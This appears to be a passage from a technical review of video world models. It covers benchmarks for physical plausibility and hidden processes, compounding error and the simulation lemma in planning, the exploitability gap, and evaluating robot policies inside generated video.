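If generators mostly imitate nearby examples, simulated footage can help by supplying examples closer to the case a developer wants. A developer who wants correct videos of a ball moving at speed 6 can add simulated clips at speeds 5 and 7. Speed 6 then lies between training examples, where Kang and colleagues found that their generators did well if the gap was small. More clips at speeds between 1 and 4 would not have the same effect. A simulator can also supply speeds and events that are rare in ordinary footage.

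Further training sometimes helps with scenes it didn't include. The gravity adapter by Thozhiyoor and colleagues was trained on single falling balls but also improved the timing of two balls relative to each other. In *ViDecide*, further training raised success on the larger puzzles from 32–51% to 38–74%. But it didn't help when the researchers moved block puzzles to a new layout. The videos broke the rules no more often than before, but training on the generator's own videos had introduced visual defects that slightly lowered its success rate. The best generator without this further training solved 36% of the block puzzles in the new layout, compared with 14% for the one that produced all frames together.

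Developers can also use a physical law as a reward. The generator makes its own videos, a program scores how well the motion in them follows the law, and further training makes high-scoring videos more likely. This requires no footage of the correct outcome. For a ball rolling without friction, the program only has to check that the ball's final speed equals its speed in the opening frames, so a developer could apply the reward at any speed for which an opening picture exists.

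But a reward, like footage, can fit more than one rule. If it only covers speeds up to 10, a rule that limits every ball's speed to 10 would earn the full reward. A generator rewarded when two blocks slide down together could also earn the reward by copying one block's motion to the other. To prevent this, the training scenes would have to include pairs that should move differently, such as blocks on ramps of different steepness.

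## Processes: showing their stages in order and continuing them out of view

Burning, pouring, melting and deflating are processes, changes that continue whether or not they are visible. A ball rolling across the picture gives evidence of its motion in every frame, but a match burning behind a curtain gets shorter with no visible evidence until the curtain opens. To generate a process correctly, a model has to retain the object's appearance, so that the same match reappears, and show the stages in the right order, with the flame before the ash. If part of the process is out of view, the model also has to advance the hidden state by the right amount.

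For a steady process, the right amount is simple to calculate. Let x be the burnt length of the match and r the rate at which it burns. If the curtain closes at time t₀ and opens at t₁, then

x(t₁) = x(t₀) + r·(t₁ − t₀)

A match that burns two millimetres per second should be 10 millimetres shorter after five seconds behind a curtain. A model that stores only the match's length when the curtain closes will show it reappearing at the same length, and a model that learned the burn rate from clips with the wrong playback speed will show it at the wrong length. The length and burn rate are both visible before the curtain closes, so the video contains enough information to predict the new length, unless someone behind the curtain may have blown out the match.

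### Four stages in one image

Image generators learn mostly from single pictures. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (Wu and Huang, 2026) presents ImageTime, a benchmark that tests whether these models can still depict a process. In each of its 750 cases, the model must draw four panels in one image, showing the initial state, the start of the action, a transition and the final state. The cases cover 375 actions in 22 domains, from kitchen work to laboratory procedures. In a case about pouring milk, the level in the glass should rise only once the milk is flowing, and the bottle should empty as the glass fills.

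OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores each image from 0 to 10 on two sets of criteria. One set covers broad abilities such as temporal order and causal consistency. The other covers narrower evidence, such as whether an object persists from panel to panel or whether a hand touches what it moves. The total is the average of the two sets' means. Some errors, such as a duplicated bottle or a missing stage, cap an image's scores, so a model can't compensate for them with attractive drawing.

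Eight models, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and the older SDXL, had one attempt at each case. Their recurring failures included characters and scenes that changed between panels, missing intermediate stages, final states that appeared too early and effects without their causes.

Because the prompt already describes the four stages, these are mostly failures of depiction, not prediction. The panels show no times, so ImageTime doesn't measure rate. Comparisons between the models need some caution because Wu and Huang rewrote 170 prompts after inspecting trial images from GPT Image 2, one of the models they tested, and the judge comes from the same company.

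### Hiding a process while it runs

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) uses a benchmark called STEVO-Bench to test whether models continue a process while it is out of view. Each of the 225 tasks provides an opening image and a prompt that starts a process, such as a hand tipping the first domino or water pouring into a glass. The prompt or a camera instruction then interrupts the view.

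The researchers hid the process in different ways for two kinds of model. They asked ordinary video generators to put cardboard or a curtain in front of the camera, or to switch off the light, and later to reveal the scene. Camera-controlled models also take a camera path as input, so the researchers gave them a path such as 30 steps to the right and 30 steps back.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether the process started, whether the object disappeared from view, whether the process advanced while hidden, whether the video was physically plausible, and whether the scene stayed coherent. To judge whether the process advanced, Gemini first predicted in words what should change. Three separate judgments then had to agree that the change happened.

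These are the results from March 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Hidden process advanced | Physically plausible | Coherent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Video generator | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | Video generator | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | Video generator | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Video generator | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
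| CogVideoX 1.5 | Video generator | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| LingBot-World | Camera-controlled | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Genie 3 | Camera-controlled | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunyuan-WorldPlay | Camera-controlled | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | Camera-controlled | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

The scores for progress are low even though any advance in the right direction counts, so a match that burned one millimetre instead of ten would pass. Coherence is a poor substitute for progress. Hunyuan-WorldPlay never advanced a hidden process but had the highest coherence, because a frozen scene is easy to keep consistent. The judge of physical plausibility likewise does not penalise a scene merely for failing to change.

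The researchers also had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate processes without hiding them. With a full view, the process advanced in 84.6% of cases and the whole video was correct in 46.2%. With the interruption, the figures were 17.4% and 12.4%. Ma and colleagues describe these as averages over the two models, but the two models' results in the main table average about 15.3% and 8.4%. No weighting of the two could produce the 12.4%, because it is higher than either model's own result. By either set of figures, interrupting the view lowers the share of cases in which the process advances by more than 67 percentage points.

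This comparison is the best evidence that the generators have learned what many of these processes look like but can't continue them out of view. In one pair of Veo 3 videos, an air mattress with an open valve deflates while the light is on but stops deflating when the prompt turns the light off. In another, a rectangular sponge is round when it reappears after an object has covered it.

The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers compared Gemini's answers with those of three people on 180 videos. On progress, Gemini agreed with a person 79.5% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. But a judge that always answered "no" would also often agree with people, since hidden processes seldom advance. On a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, where guessing scores 0.5, Gemini scored 0.644 and people 0.623. The difference between Veo 3 and Sora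 2 Pro could therefore easily be noise, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 84.6% to 17.4%.

The table also seems to include some videos in which the process never disappeared, although the stated rules exclude them. CogVideoX hid the process in only 22.2% of tasks, or about 50. With one video per task, a single success among those would be a 2% success rate, not 0.5%. This problem affects Veo 3 less because that model hid the process in 81.6% of tasks.

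### Moving cameras and still scenes

Most camera-controlled models froze the scene as the camera turned. When they did continue a process, they often did not follow the specified camera path. In a video of a rocket launch, the model was instructed to turn the camera right but tilted it slightly upwards with the rocket.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data cause both failures. A model needs footage from many camera paths to learn camera control, and renderings of three-dimensional scenes can supply that footage. Hunyuan-WorldPlay's training data include renderings of reconstructed scenes, and LingBot-World's include scenes from a game engine. Only the camera moves in these clips. Much of the general footage used to train such models shows buildings and rooms full of static objects, and recordings of games rarely show natural processes like melting or burning.

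If this is right, the models have learned a false association much like the one between colour and shape in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The renderings fit both the rule that turning a camera doesn't affect the world and the rule that the world stands still while the camera turns. Footage in which a camera turns away from a running process and later returns would fit only the first.

This explanation is a conjecture. The researchers observed the frozen scenes and the conflict with camera control, but they didn't train a model on different footage to see whether the problems disappeared. It also can't account for the ordinary video generators, which stopped processes behind a curtain or in the dark without any camera movement. Ma and colleagues attribute those failures to processing all frames together, because frames that show only a curtain contain no information about the process,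 but they haven't tested that explanation either.

Adding a memory module didn't solve the problem in the one case they examined. VMem stores earlier views of a scene to reproduce when the camera returns. It reproduced the opening frame quite accurately, but the process was still at its old stage. The researchers give examples instead of a score because VMem's videos always contained severe visual errors while the camera turned. The burning match example can still explain this behaviour, since a store of past views contains x(t₀), but something else has to calculate r·(t₁ − t₀) and add it.

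### Tests of memory

Researchers published several other tests of this kind in 2026. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) counts four benchmarks of memory in video world models within eight weeks. In October, *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added one that covers people, objects, environments and dynamic events. Some failures in these tests are plain forgetting. *Persistent Computational State* reports that an analysis called WorldTrace found that generators lose old scenes because they can no longer retrieve the content, although it is still stored.

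*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 reference clips in which the camera leaves a changing object and then returns to it. Of these, 196 were rendered in a game engine and 164 are footage of real processes, such as pouring powder. Ten models received the first frame and a prompt, and seven of them also accepted camera poses or actions.

One of the main scores measures whether the object reappears:

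score = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Here n is the number of frames after the camera returns, and pᵢ is the confidence with which a segmentation program finds the object in frame i, or zero if it finds nothing. Hunyuan-WorldPlay had the highest score, 0.582. LTX-Video came third with 0.330, largely because it barely moved the camera and the object never left the picture.

This score measures only whether a recognisable object comes back, so an ice cube that returned unmelted could get full marks. Chen and colleagues also had Gemini answer questions about whether each object kept its identity, path and state while out of view. LTX-Video scored highest at 57.0%, followed by Hunyuan-WorldPlay at 55.6%, so a nearly static camera raised the score from these questions too.

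In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models. Their benchmark, WRBench, scores a returned object only if it really left the view and came back. In one scene, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed, but in some generated videos it was still on the floor, and in others it had vanished or split into duplicates.

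Only 2,073 of the videos met the condition. GEN3C, which builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from source footage, met it in 73.0% of its videos. Hailuo 2.3 met it in 6.3% because it usually kept the subject in view. Good image quality therefore did not show that a model had been tested on the difficult case.

A vision-language model scored the state of each returned object by answering yes-or-no questions, and the score is the average probability it gave to the correct answers. A judge with no information could also produce a score of 0.5, so that score doesn't mean that half the objects were correct. The models' averages ranged from 0.445 to 0.777, and the highest came from a model that met the condition in only 1% of its videos.

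Lu and colleagues conclude that models resume an object in the state in which it left the view, but their averages alone don't establish this. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher after the object returned than while it was visible. The two scores cover different sets of videos, so they aren't directly comparable, but they can't show that hiding the object made the models do worse. STEVO-Bench's comparison with a full view is better evidence of that effect.

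Models tested on WRBench had more difficulty with objects that changed in place than with objects that moved elsewhere. Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, lowered the score for the returned state by 0.068 on average, while movement raised it by 0.038. GEN3C scored 0.559 on changes in place and 0.711 on events with movement. Lu and colleagues suggest that a moving object gives the model a new position to track against a static background, whereas a folded cloth does not. GEN3C also relies on a record of where surfaces were, which can't include changes that happened after the camera turned away.

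Increasing Wan 2.1 from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters did not improve its score for the returned state, which fell from 0.657 to 0.621. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 videos, so the drop is only weak evidence that larger models do worse.

### Systems that advance what the camera doesn't show

Several research groups have built systems that explicitly update objects that are out of view. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses one component to advance the state of the world and another to draw the frames, so the world keeps changing while the camera points elsewhere.

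LiveWorld stores the static background as a cloud of three-dimensional points. When it detects something that moves, such as a dog eating, it places a fixed virtual camera, called a monitor, in front of it. It can run up to three monitors at once. While the user's camera is elsewhere, a video generator continues the scene from the monitor's position. The system then converts the latest frames into points and inserts them into the background when the user looks back. Ordinary generators stop an event when it leaves the user's view, but LiveWorld can continue it because the monitor keeps the dog in view of the generator.

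Duan and colleagues tested LiveWorld on 400 sequences, each 260 frames long (about 16 seconds). A vision-language model judged whether the events, and the state of the scene when the camera returned to its original position, matched a script. On the first return, 59.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 18.5% when the researchers turned off updates to unseen objects. On the second return, the figures were 54.6% and 14.0%. In a harder test with two events at once, human raters found both events correct in 26% of cases with the updates and in none without them.

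The scripts also specify what the dog does next for the monitor, so LiveWorld doesn't have to predict it. Another measure in the study compares the position of returned objects with the monitor's own predictions, which favours LiveWorld by design. In the independent tests by Lu and colleagues, LiveWorld scored only 0.600 for the state of returned objects, no better than many models without monitors, and sometimes brought back a duplicate of the subject.

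*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) replaces the monitors with a second, panoramic video. The system generates the user's view and a low-resolution 360-degree view together, and each view can draw on the other at the same moment, so an object that leaves the user's view keeps moving in the panorama.

To build the training data, the researchers extracted the view of a virtual turning camera from each of 23,000 real panoramic videos. Because the panorama also covers what lies outside that view, the training pairs show how unseen objects move, which renderings of static scenes cannot. Another 12,000 videos came from a driving simulator, where the researchers could place the panoramic camera away from the user's camera.

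Choi and colleagues measured how far and in what direction objects moved while out of view, a stricter test than one that accepts any progress. On simulated scenes, the version that generated a panorama scored 0.531 for agreement with the correct motion (higher is better), compared with 0.387 for a version that did not. But it scored lower on whether objects left and returned as expected, at 0.580 against 0.674. Adding a second panoramic view raised this score to 0.722 and barely changed the accuracy of the motion.

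These results show that a model can learn from suitable footage to move objects that are out of view, but the test is limited. Its videos contain only 77 frames, or a few seconds, and the system needs a complete panorama to start from. The test also measures only changes of position, not changes in place like melting or folding, which were harder in WRBench.

Training on suitable footage doesn't guarantee success either. HyDRA, a model with a dedicated memory, was trained on synthetic clips of objects that leave and re-enter the view. In WRBench it scored 0.445 for the state of returned objects, the lowest of all 23 models. Lu and colleagues found that when it had to show something it had not observed, it reverted to the look of its training clips.

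Another approach updates the memory without drawing the unseen region at all. Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, give the model a memory laid out like a map, with a separate layer for each of several velocities ν. In its simplest form, the update is

h(t+1, ν) = S(ν − a(t)) · σ(W ⋆ h(t, ν) + U ⋆ f(t))

The expression inside σ combines the old layer h with the new picture f, and f affects only the visible part of the map. W and U are learned filters, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. S then shifts the whole layer by the velocity ν minus the camera's movement a(t). If an object moves two cells to the right per step, the layer for that velocity carries it two cells further each step, whether or not the camera shows it. This is the same calculation as for the burning match, with position in place of burnt length and velocity in place of burning rate.

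The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits that drift across a plane larger than the visible window. The model learned to predict 20 frames but stayed accurate for 150. Its average squared error per pixel over those 150 frames was 0.0018, compared with 0.0334 without the velocity layers and 0.2111 for a video generator that relied on its recent frames.

In a three-dimensional room where coloured blocks bounce off the walls, a more elaborate version had an error of 0.0015 over 210 frames, compared with 0.0217 for the same kind of generator. A small network could read the blocks' positions from this version's memory 96% of the time, but from the generator's internal state less than 1% of the time. In eight trials of finding a red block, an agent that used the memory finished on average 0.25 units from the ideal distance, compared with 4.1 for an agent that used the generator.

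Here the improvement clearly comes from advancing the hidden state, because the errors return when the velocity layers are removed. But the design builds in the assumption that objects move as rigid shapes at one of a fixed set of velocities. Melting ice doesn't shift across a map, so this kind of memory would need a different update rule to model melting. Lillemark and colleagues name changes of shape and more realistic scenes as future work.

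A clock tests more directly whether a hidden state advances by the right amount. In Dong Yuqing's interview *对话智源王仲远* (2026), Wang Zhongyuan, the head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a bottle filling with water beside a clock while the camera turns away and back. If 10 or 20 seconds have passed, the clock should show it, but Wang says mainstream video generators don't manage this. He presented early results from the Academy's own world model, Physis-v0.1, in which a clock showed the correct elapsed time when it came back into view.

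Wang calls this version very early, and a demonstration without a success rate can't show how reliably the clock keeps time. A clock is also an unusually easy process, because every correct clock runs at the same rate. Before the camera turns away, the model has to measure how fast the bottle is filling, so comparing the water level with the clock when the camera returns would be a harder test than checking the clock alone.

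## Planning with a learned simulator over many steps

An agent can use a world model to try out actions before it carries them out. A robot filling a bottle, for example, can predict the water level for several possible moments of closing the tap and choose the moment that leaves the bottle full. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, describe this kind of planning as a loop. The agent starts from an observation and a goal, and proposes several sequences of actions, A₁ to A_M. For each sequence A_m, the world model predicts a video Ô_m of what would follow. A scoring function S, which may be a vision-language model, then selects

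m* = argmax S(A_m, Ô_m)

which is the sequence whose predicted result serves the goal best. The agent carries out the first part of that sequence, observes what really happened, and starts again from the new observation.

### How errors grow

To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds the model's output back in as the next input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the compounding error phenomenon. How fast it grows depends on the system. Suppose each prediction adds an error of one millimetre to an object's position, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by K at every step. After n steps the error can reach

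1 mm × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose a learned simulator adds 1 millimetre of error at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor K. For a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, K might be 0.9, and the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres. If K is 1, the error reaches 100 millimetres after 100 steps. For a pencil tipping over, K might be 1.1, and after 50 steps the error is more than a metre, so the prediction is useless.

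Other errors are all-or-nothing, such as predicting that a gripper holds a cup when it has missed. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model with a wrong estimate of one cup's weight may fail at every step that involves that cup and at no others.

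The simulation lemma, a standard result, does not assume independence. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare a real environment with a model that has the same states and actions. In every state, the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones add up to at most ε_T. If the model moves 1% of the probability from right outcomes to wrong ones, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum counts both the missing 1% and the extra 1%. Lobel and Parr prove that after t steps the predicted and true distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With ε_T = 0.02 and 100 steps, this is again about 37%.

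If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the usual form of the lemma limits the error in the predicted total over H steps to

ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4

With perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.02, the limit on the error is 0.45 for 10 steps and 49.5 for 100, so it is 110 times as large for a plan ten times as long. For 1,000 steps the formula gives 4,995, although the total reward can't exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr's tighter version gives 0.44, 36.6 and 900 for the three lengths, and the error reaches these values in a simple environment with two states.

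These are worst cases, and many models will do better. But models of images may fail to meet the lemma's assumption. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives this as the likely reason learned models do worse in practice than the theory suggests. Developers often train a model to predict a single next state with a small squared error. A picture in which the cup has partly merged with the gripper can be close to the right picture, pixel by pixel, and still show something that never happens. In the lemma's terms, a model that is certain of this picture has the largest possible error. It then has to continue from a state unlike anything in its training data.

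Jiang shows that a small squared error is enough for planning if the value of a state changes smoothly with the state. Predicting a cup's position five millimetres too far to the left is harmless in the middle of a table, but at the edge, where the value changes abruptly, the same error can make the simulator wrong about whether the cup falls.

Agents that copy an expert's actions, without using a world model, have a similar problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem by Ross and Bagnell:

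J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Suppose a learner imitates an expert over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the learner's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, measured only in states that the expert visits. The theorem says that the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and if that mistake leads somewhere the expert never went, it may get every remaining step wrong. For ε = 0.001, the limit on the extra cost is 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. In some problems, the extra cost does grow quadratically.

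Ross and colleagues also give a formula for the average number of mistakes in an example of sequence prediction, where a predictor is wrong with probability ε when it receives the correct previous output. With ε = 0.01, it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average if it always receives the correct previous output. If it receives its own previous output instead, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

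Timing errors can accumulate over a rollout even when every frame looks right. Suppose a model simulates a pendulum with a period that is 1% too long, an error a viewer would hardly notice in a single swing. After 50 real swings, the simulated pendulum has made only about 49.5, so it is half a cycle behind, at one end of its arc while the real one is at the other. A robot that timed its pushes by this prediction would now slow the pendulum down instead of speeding it up.

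### What frequent observation corrects

Each new observation replaces the predicted state with the real one, so errors accumulate only between observations. If the robot observes the pendulum every five swings, the timing error stays at or below a twentieth of a cycle. The robot can also use the observation to correct its model. A lag of a twentieth of a cycle after five swings means the predicted period is 1% too long, and a robot that adjusts it can then predict many more swings. But the first observation has to come early. After 101 real swings, the predicted pendulum has made exactly 100, so the two are in step and an observation at that point would not reveal the error, which is another case of aliasing.

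The bottle shows the same benefit for a process without a rhythm. Suppose it fills in 10 seconds, but the model predicts 11. A robot that plans only once, at the start, closes the tap a second late and spills a tenth of a bottle. If the robot looks again after nine seconds, it sees that a tenth of the bottle is still empty and predicts that filling it will take 1.1 seconds, when it will actually take one. It then closes the tap 0.1 seconds late and spills only a hundredth of a bottle, even though the model's error about the rate hasn't changed.

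Observation helps with all-or-nothing errors if the agent can repeat a failed step. If the agent in the example with 99% reliability checks its progress after every ten steps and repeats a failed block once, each block succeeds about 99.1% of the time, and all ten succeed about 91% of the time, up from 37%. The agent must notice the failure and be able to undo it, so it can recover from missing a cup it tried to pick up but not from breaking it.

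Some agents that learn inside a world model use only short rollouts. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers keep rollouts to fewer than about ten steps because errors grow quadratically.

Short plans can also fail. A robot that looks only ten steps ahead in a maze may walk into a dead end because the dead end is closer to the goal in a straight line. New observations also can't correct the simulator's errors about things the camera doesn't show, such as the hidden processes that video generators tend to freeze.

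### Why planners find the simulator's mistakes

Growing errors matter more when a planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted score than when it picks plans at random. Choosing the highest score favours both good plans and plans that the simulator mistakenly overrates.

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans that would each succeed 50% of the time, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 75% on average, but the plan will still succeed only half the time. Comparing 1,000 plans raises the average highest estimate to about 82%, which makes the prediction less accurate without improving the success rate.

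Search does help if the plans differ in their true success rates. If those rates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate among 100 plans is about 85%, while the chosen plan actually succeeds about 68% of the time. That is better than an average plan, but only half the predicted gain is real. The same effect appears in Lobel and Parr's analysis. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound in the simulation lemma, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

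Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose to measure this as the exploitability gap:

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

where π̂ is the policy that a planner or training program found by using the model, Ĵ is its value in the model, and J is its value in reality. In the first example above, the gap is 25 percentage points. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works on world models for training, planning or testing robots, and found essentially none that reported this gap. They present the count as a reading of the main metrics and not a full audit of every appendix.

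A simulator with higher average accuracy can still lead to plans that fail. If it correctly predicts 999 grasps in 1,000 but shows the last one lifting a cup that would slip, a planner that searches thoroughly will choose that grasp whenever it looks easier than the others. A safer planner would also need an estimate of the simulator's uncertainty, so that it can avoid plans whose predicted success depends on situations unlike those in the simulator's training data. Frequent observation limits the damage because the robot detects after a few steps that the cup has slipped.

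### Picture quality and success at tasks

Yu and colleagues sort tests of world models into eight levels. The lower four cover whether the model's video looks real, matches a recorded future, follows the instruction and seems physically plausible. The upper four cover whether different actions lead to the right differences in outcome, whether the model predicts success or reward, whether it ranks policies correctly, and whether it improves decisions. They give the example of a hypothetical model that makes excellent videos of a robot grasping an object, but shows nearly the same smooth grasp whatever the command. This model would do well on the lower levels but be useless for choosing a grasp.

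*WorldArena* (2026) found a milder version of this. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited gains on robot-specific measures, while models built for robots did better on structure and interaction.

*World-in-World* tests usefulness directly by letting an agent plan with each model in a simulated environment and counting successes. In active recognition, the agent has to identify an object that it first sees from a bad angle or partly hidden. In image-goal navigation, it has to find the place where a given photograph was taken. A third task requires it to explore a building and answer a question, and the fourth covers four kinds of manipulation with a robot arm. These are the main results for agents whose proposals come from a vision-language model:

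| Task | Episodes | No world model | Best result without extra training on the task's actions | Best result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition, success | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Image-goal navigation, success | 144 | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Question answering, score | 184 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Manipulation, success | 200 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models helped most when the agent had to predict how a still scene would look from another position. In recognition tasks they also gave the agent extra views for identifying the object, so not all of that gain comes from better planning. In manipulation tasks, no world model improved the result without extra training, and the best gain with that training was four episodes out of 200. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact and the robot's movements. World models helped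 a weaker manipulation policy much more, raising its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, which is about what the stronger policy achieved without one.

The researchers conclude that control matters more than appearance. Agents succeeded more often with models whose predicted views resembled what the agent saw after acting, whereas high visual scores did not guarantee success. One exception is that the best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no extra training and received the agent's planned actions only as a text prompt alongside the picture. The researchers did not report its results on the other tasks, so it isn't clear whether it would also have done best on those that require precise movement.

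Raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 also raised one model's success in recognition from 53.4% to 61.0%. With this modest amount of search, real differences between plans evidently mattered more than the simulator errors that a planner can exploit.

These comparisons show how much a given policy gains from a world model, but not whether planning with a world model is better than training a policy to act directly. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found no benchmark that runs both approaches under the same closed-loop conditions and compares them ability by ability.

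### Testing robot policies inside a video model

A world model can also be used to test robot policies. The policy receives a generated picture and chooses an action, the model generates the next picture, and this continues until the task ends. Trials on real robots are slow, so developers would like to use these simulated trials to find out which of several policies is best.

This use is harder than the planning loop described above because no real observation corrects the model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate and break control when an agent acts repeatedly on generated futures. Yu and colleagues note that many models look strong when they continue real recordings but get much worse when they continue their own output.

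WorldGym, a video model built to test robot policies, can misestimate how well a policy works on a real robot. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (Oh and Yun, 2026) compares WorldGym's published results for OpenVLA, a policy that turns pictures and instructions into robot movements, with results on a real robot. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the success rate was 66% in WorldGym and 79% in reality. WorldGym greatly underestimated success at putting a carrot on a plate (40% against 80%) and overestimated success at stacking one cup on another (60% against 45%). The correlation between the two sets of results across the five tasks is only about 0.36, though five tasks are too few for a reliable figure.

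Oh and Yun then tried discarding distorted videos. They generated 30 per task and gave each an anomaly score based on how consistently surfaces and pixels moved from frame to frame. The least distorted third had an average success rate of 74.6%, compared with 66.2% for a random set, which brought the average 8.4 points closer to the real rate. Much of this improvement comes from overestimates on some tasks offsetting underestimates on others. In their figures for each task, the average gap from the real success rate fell only from 20 points to 18, and the gap for stacking cups grew from 18 to 34. The most distorted third also had a higher average than the random set, at 70.2%.

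The filter does not detect failures that leave the video undistorted. When the robot misses an eggplant completely, the video is still smooth and consistent, so it gets a good score. A consistent video can also be wrong about whether the real robot would have missed.

Newer models can do much better. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a test with 12 combinations of policy and task, some lasting more than half a minute. Success rates in its model correlated at 0.95 with those on real robots, compared with 0.67 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for an earlier robot model, Ctrl-World.

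A high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates themselves are right. Without recordings of failures in its training, ProWorld already had a correlation of 0.93, but its results followed the line

success in the model = 0.76 × real success + 18.4

in percentage points, so a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Training on failures lowered this to 10.5%. A developer who only wants to rank policies can ignore the offset. A planner can't, because a simulator that turns some failures into successes offers exactly the kind of mistake that search will find. The test also used a fixed set of policies, none of which a program had optimised against the model, so the correlation may not hold for policies trained inside it.

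### Training on the model's own output and on recorded actions

For imitation, a proven remedy is to train the learner on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, the learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these answers together with the earlier ones. If ε now measures disagreement in situations that the learner itself visits, the theorem becomes

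J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.3, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues found that the method also did better than earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

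This is harder to apply to a world model, because an expert can supply an answer for almost any situation, but nobody can film what follows a generated picture in which a cup has half dissolved. Developers can instead give the model its own flawed frames as input and the recorded future as the correct answer, so that it learns to return to realistic states. The orbit models trained on slightly noisy positions used the same principle, and their planets stopped flying away. This training keeps a rollout realistic, but the model can return to a realistic state other than the one the action would have caused.

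Data with recorded actions address that second problem, as long as nothing hidden influenced both the actions and their results. In *World-in-World*, training on examples from the task's own range of actions raised Wan 2.1's success rate from 38.2% to 45.1% in navigation and from 58.3% to 62.6% in recognition. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 80,000 raised its recognition success from 60.3% to 63.3%. After 40,000 examples, Wan 2.2 was only about as good as Wan 2.1, although it was larger and had learned from much more web video.

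The test scenes were new to the models, but they came from the same simulators as the training examples. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, generators in unfamiliar environments may produce what usually happens in their original training videos instead of the effect of the commanded action. Yu and colleagues write that when developers infer actions from human video instead of recording them, a test of the predicted effects tests the whole pipeline, including the program that inferred the actions.

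### Planning in an abstract space

A world model can predict a compact description of the scene, without details such as texture, instead of generating pictures. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of the encoder V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input, plans this way. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning with generated pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. Faster planning allows more frequent correction, but 16 seconds is still too slow to catch a cup that tips over.

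A fast model that predicts one small step at a time still needs many steps to reach a distant goal. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, reduce the number with a hierarchy of models. The researchers, who include Yann LeCun, come from his company AMI Labs and several universities. In their main experiments, one step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level looks for a few large steps that minimise

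‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final state in that level's description and g is the goal in the same description. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and the lowest level chooses the actual movements. The agent carries out some of them, observes and plans again.

Their most striking result comes from Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. A single-level model reached the goal in 18% of trials, while a three-level model reached it in 73% and used less computation for planning. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%.

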